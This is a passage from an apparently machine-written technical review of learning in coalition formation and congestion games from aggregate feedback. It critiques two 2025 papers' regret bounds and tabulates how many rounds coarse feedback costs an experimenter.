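The other problem is the number of groups. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups and 30 can form over a billion, and the average for one group gives no information about another. Adding up the error bars as before gives a bound that grows exponentially with n. A regression on the n(n−1)/2 pair values, with one bonus for all agents as in Cui and colleagues' method, would avoid both problems.

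In a second 2025 paper, *Decentralized Online Learning by Selfish Agents in Coalition Formation*, Cohen and Agmon consider agents who share no data and see only their own totals. They state a regret of order $n^4\sqrt T$, but the steps in the paper don't support this. The paper bounds the error of each agent's estimate by $n^3\log(nT/\delta)$ divided by the exploration rate, which it sets to 1/T. The errors therefore add up to a term that grows as T², which is worse than a bound for agents who learn nothing.

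As the decentralised paper points out, uniform mixing is exactly stable in this model, so agents can achieve zero regret without learning. Neither paper's bound can therefore be optimal up to logarithmic factors if agents may mix, although both papers claim that it is. Whether the bounds are optimal is a more meaningful question for learners that must play pure outcomes, as the centralised method does.

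### What coarse feedback costs an experimenter

The table gives the number of rounds needed for a gap of at most ε in at least one round, without constants and logarithms:

| Setting | Separate utilities | Totals only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games, central learner | nF²/ε² | n²F³/ε² | nF |
| Congestion games, separate learners | n¹²F⁹/ε⁶ | n¹²F¹²/ε⁶ | F³ |
| Coalitions, pooled data | n³/ε² | n⁶/ε² (stated, not established) | n³ |
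| Coalitions, separate learners | – | n⁸/ε² (stated, not established) | – |

For ten players and five facilities, the bounds in the first row give 50 times as many rounds with totals. As with the offline bounds, this ratio compares two upper limits, so the true ratio may be different. But the number of extra rounds is finite, because a learner that can choose the joint actions can always create the records that separate the unknown values.

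In the earlier example of two agents whose totals cancel, the log has no round with both agents in slot 1 alone. A learner that can experiment sends both there for one round and identifies the game from the total, which is either 1 or −1. A learner limited to the fixed log still has a gap of at least 7/16 in one of the games after a trillion records.
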